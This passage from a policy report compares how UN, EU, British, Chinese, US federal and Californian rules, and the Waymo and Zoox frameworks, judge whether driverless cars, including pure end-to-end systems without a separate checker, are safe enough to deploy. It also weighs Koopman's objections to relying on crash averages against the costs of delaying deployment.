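Both texts rely on the safety case. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need audited safety management systems and must show that their simulations are credible. A co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), said the rules rely more on these systems, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that the January draft set no quantitative performance requirements and did not mandate any specific technology. A pure end-to-end system is therefore eligible,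 but its developer would have to persuade an approval authority without a verified checker to support the safety case.

The general standard requires the car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, but the text does not specify how to measure it. Proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers compare the car with a model of a reference driver, assess its behavior, or combine approaches, and would not presume any option to be better. Waymo's ReD is a reference-driver model.

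The US car industry and its critics both object to this vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group, argues that nobody can currently quantify the standard and that US law requires standards to be objective. Consumer Reports (2026) also wants objective criteria and independent assessment, because it fears that safety cases will otherwise become unreviewed statements by the manufacturers. The Alliance's objection could lead to weaker requirements, while that of Consumer Reports could lead to stronger ones.

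The Alliance also objects to the draft's requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions". No system can meet this requirement literally. But it resembles the goal of RSS, and a developer with a verified collision rule would have more evidence to show an assessor than one with only a low crash rate.

Under the UN texts, a car designed to drive without a human ready to take over must reach a mitigated risk condition (their term for a minimal risk condition) by itself. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee that the car stops somewhere safe. The rationale for a proposed revision, SAE's *ADS* (2026), explains that the reporting rules require a manufacturer to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a case in which the car reaches it in an unsafe place. The manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that comes to a stable stop on a railway crossing under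 that reporting item, unless something hits it.

The draft also covered what a car does after a collision. The Alliance quotes a requirement that includes "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" and complains that in many places no such agent would be nearby. This requirement would have ruled out the pullover in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The EU text is less clear. It requires the car to aim to stop after a collision and then perform a minimal risk maneuver, which could be read as permission to move to the roadside.

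### The EU, Britain and China

The EU comes closest to requiring a statistical comparison. Its regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. But the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data "where available", how competent and careful drivers perform, and the state of the technology. A new system has few driverless miles before approval, so most of the evidence for this comparison has to come from simulation and test drives.

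The application must describe the car's fallback strategy, including its minimal risk maneuver. During this maneuver the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², which reduces the risk of being hit from behind. The car must also record each emergency operation and minimal risk maneuver, together with the software version. These records would help an assessor separate the evidence for one version from that for the next. They would not show how often a checker rejected a plan, because the car does not have to record the rejections themselves.

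A pure end-to-end robotaxi could qualify under these rules, but not yet in large numbers. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, registrations are limited to 1,500 a year per vehicle type. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) explains that a March 2026 amendment lifted the limit only for cars that park themselves.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to improve road safety in Great Britain. An authorized vehicle must drive both safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so illegal driving counts as a failure even when nobody gets hurt. The Act does not prescribe an architecture,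 so a pure end-to-end system could meet it. The developer would still have to show that the network obeys traffic law, and the detailed rules will determine how to show this.

On July 30, 2026, China published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 4 car must be able to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how serious the failure is. This standard too requires a safe stop but does not by itself require a checker.

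### US federal law and California

The US federal government does not approve cars before sale. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists its responsibilities as safety standards, exemptions from them, defects and research. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and as of mid-2026 none of the standards covered how well an automated system drives. A company can therefore put a pure end-to-end system into service without showing NHTSA that it has a checker or reporting a crash rate, if the vehicle meets the standards or has an exemption. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes several bills that could create a federal framework, but they were still proposals.

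Federal regulators mostly put pressure on developers after something has gone wrong. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond properly to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. The term is consistent with ISO 21448, under which a car can be unsafe even when nothing in it is broken. A developer could respond by retraining the planner, adding a rule to the checker, or keeping the cars away from emergencies.

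California requires more before cars enter service. Its April 2026 rules require a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations, and 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before a light vehicle can move to the next, according to Automotive Fleet. That is too few miles to demonstrate safety statistically. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is roughly 15 times the human rate of police-reported crashes in the IIHS study.

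According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), manufacturers must also describe how the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if it is too badly impaired to do so. They do not have to describe a component that checks plans while everything is working.

California has also replaced its disengagement reports with others that are more relevant to a fallback layer. Companies testing vehicles must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, including what kind of object the car perceived. Hard braking is defined as a slowdown of at least 3 m/s at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. These reports could reveal a checker that often brakes unnecessarily, but they do not show whether the checker or the planner initiated the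 braking. The requirement also does not apply to commercially deployed fleets such as Waymo's.

A deployed fleet must report immobilizations, including whether the car stopped on rail tracks or blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars were immobilized at once. However, a stop counts only if a person has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Of the 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco power outage, perhaps few besides the 63 known retrievals would have counted.

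The rules also let the state restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types, hours or weather conditions. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

### Waymo's and Zoox's frameworks

Developers have published frameworks for their safety cases rather than the complete cases. A framework describes the kinds of evidence the company uses, but does not include enough of the results for an outsider to repeat the company's safety assessment.

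Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* sets the absence of unreasonable risk as the top-level goal. It classifies hazards as architectural, behavioral or arising in daily operation. Waymo must justify its acceptance criteria and the credibility of its evidence, and it repeats the assessment when it adds a city or a new vehicle.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Waymo's Francesca Favarò and colleagues, explains how the company approves new software. The readiness criteria include conventional system safety, tests of collision avoidance, and predicted collision risk. A release needs both engineering evidence and predicted outcomes, so a low predicted crash rate does not excuse a failure on another criterion. But the criteria do not depend on any particular architecture, and the *Blueprint* is likewise meant for any company that builds driverless systems.

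Waymo's published framework does not require a separate validation layer, even though Waymo stated in August 2026 that such a layer is non-negotiable. The two positions are compatible, since a company can hold its own design to a stricter rule than the one it offers to others. A competitor with a pure end-to-end system could therefore use the framework without having a validation layer. It is unknown how much Waymo's own safety case relies on the layer.

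Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published its framework in September 2026 and gives more weight to outcomes. Its main measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to anyone involved. Zoox derives its human benchmark from federal crash and mileage data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses. It aims to be "significantly safer" than that benchmark but doesn't give a figure. It updates the estimate before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations.

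Most of the evidence for a new software version has to come from simulation. Zoox searches for variations of a scene that are likely to end in a collision, then weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such scenes. For example, if cars cut in sharply once every 10,000 miles and the simulated robotaxi hits one in 1,000 of them, this scene adds 0.1 collisions per million miles. If cars actually cut in three times as often, it adds 0.3. Before driverless use, Zoox also tests the new software in vehicles with human drivers on board.

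Zoox acknowledges that the main measure is not sufficient, because it gives little weight to rare emergencies. Suppose the target is at most one injury per million miles, and the estimate for ordinary driving is 0.80. Suppose also that a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 50 million miles, and the car always hits the child although a good driver would have stopped. That adds only 0.02 injuries per million miles, so the software still passes easily. Zoox therefore has a separate set of rare scenarios, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a simulated human driver.

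The Zoox framework also describes a fallback layer, an extra collision checker that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the planned trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. This is a stronger claim of independence than any Waymo has published. Zoox does not describe the checker's sensors, training data or error rates, so common-cause failures cannot be ruled out. The framework also sets no separate target for the checker. Its benefit is presumably included in the total miles per collision, where a better planner could make up for a worse checker.

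### Mobileye's second criterion

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a different reason for not relying on averages alone. The first of Mobileye's two criteria is that the system fails no more often than human drivers. The second is that the system eliminates unreasonable risk and the company is open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

They argue that human crash statistics reflect a lot of illegal and careless driving, which is not an acceptable standard for a machine. Society also judges drivers on whether they take care, not only on whether they crash. For example, overtaking on a blind bend is wrong even if the road turns out to be empty.

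A pure end-to-end system could meet the first criterion with enough miles. The second requires the developer to identify specific risks and show that the system avoids them, which is easier with explicit rules or separate perception channels. The weakness is that the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable, and although publishing that decision lets others dispute it, the decision may still be wrong.

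### Whether a low crash rate is enough

Philip Koopman, who analyzed the Cruise crash and led the drafting of UL 4600, takes the objection to averages further. He argues that a system can be unacceptable for three reasons even if it has fewer crashes than human drivers.

The first is reckless behavior, such as the speeding past schools alleged in the petition about Tesla's robotaxis. A person who drives this way commits an offense even with a perfect record.

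The second is that an average can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis driving the same miles would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would double, and the pedestrians never chose to ride in a robotaxi. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is also far below the human rate, so its record shows no such shift. Another fleet might shift risk in this way, and regulators would find out only if they examined casualties by type of victim.

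Once a company knows that its cars drive into closed lanes, it can no longer attribute further incidents of this kind to bad luck, and a good average safety record does not excuse them. Similarly, under US defect law, NHTSA can seek a recall for a dangerous fault without showing that the vehicle is worse than average overall.

These reasons favor evidence about specific behavior, though they do not imply that a car needs a checker. A verified rule can provide such evidence, unlike an average. For example, a proof that the car never exceeds a school-zone limit when the map and clock are correct would directly address one complaint. But closed lanes and emergency scenes are among the hazards that simple rules handle worst, so a fallback layer would not automatically satisfy Koopman either.

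The usual reply is that delay leads to more deaths, because if robotaxis are already safer than human drivers, more dangerous drivers may cover the miles that robotaxis are not allowed to drive. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes this case by comparing a policy of admitting driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Admitting them at 10% saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, which assume that the cars keep improving after they enter service.

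Delaying even one fleet can do substantial harm. Suppose a fleet would drive 200 million miles a year and have serious-injury crashes at half the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. If human drivers drove those miles instead, a one-year delay would lead to about 21 more such crashes. That harm would be hard to justify if the only benefit were a neater safety case.

However, regulators can usually restrict part of a fleet's driving instead of pausing all of it. In this example, a three-month pause would lead to about five more serious-injury crashes, while a three-month ban on a tenth of the miles would lead to about half of one, at the same rates. California restricted Waymo in this way in November 2026. It banned freeway driving, where the defect had recurred, and left the city service running, where the evidence is good.

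The reply also assumes that the system is known to be safer. That is reasonable for Waymo's city driving, but the safety case still has to establish it for a company with two million driverless miles, or for a retrained model that differs greatly from the one whose driving produced the safety record.
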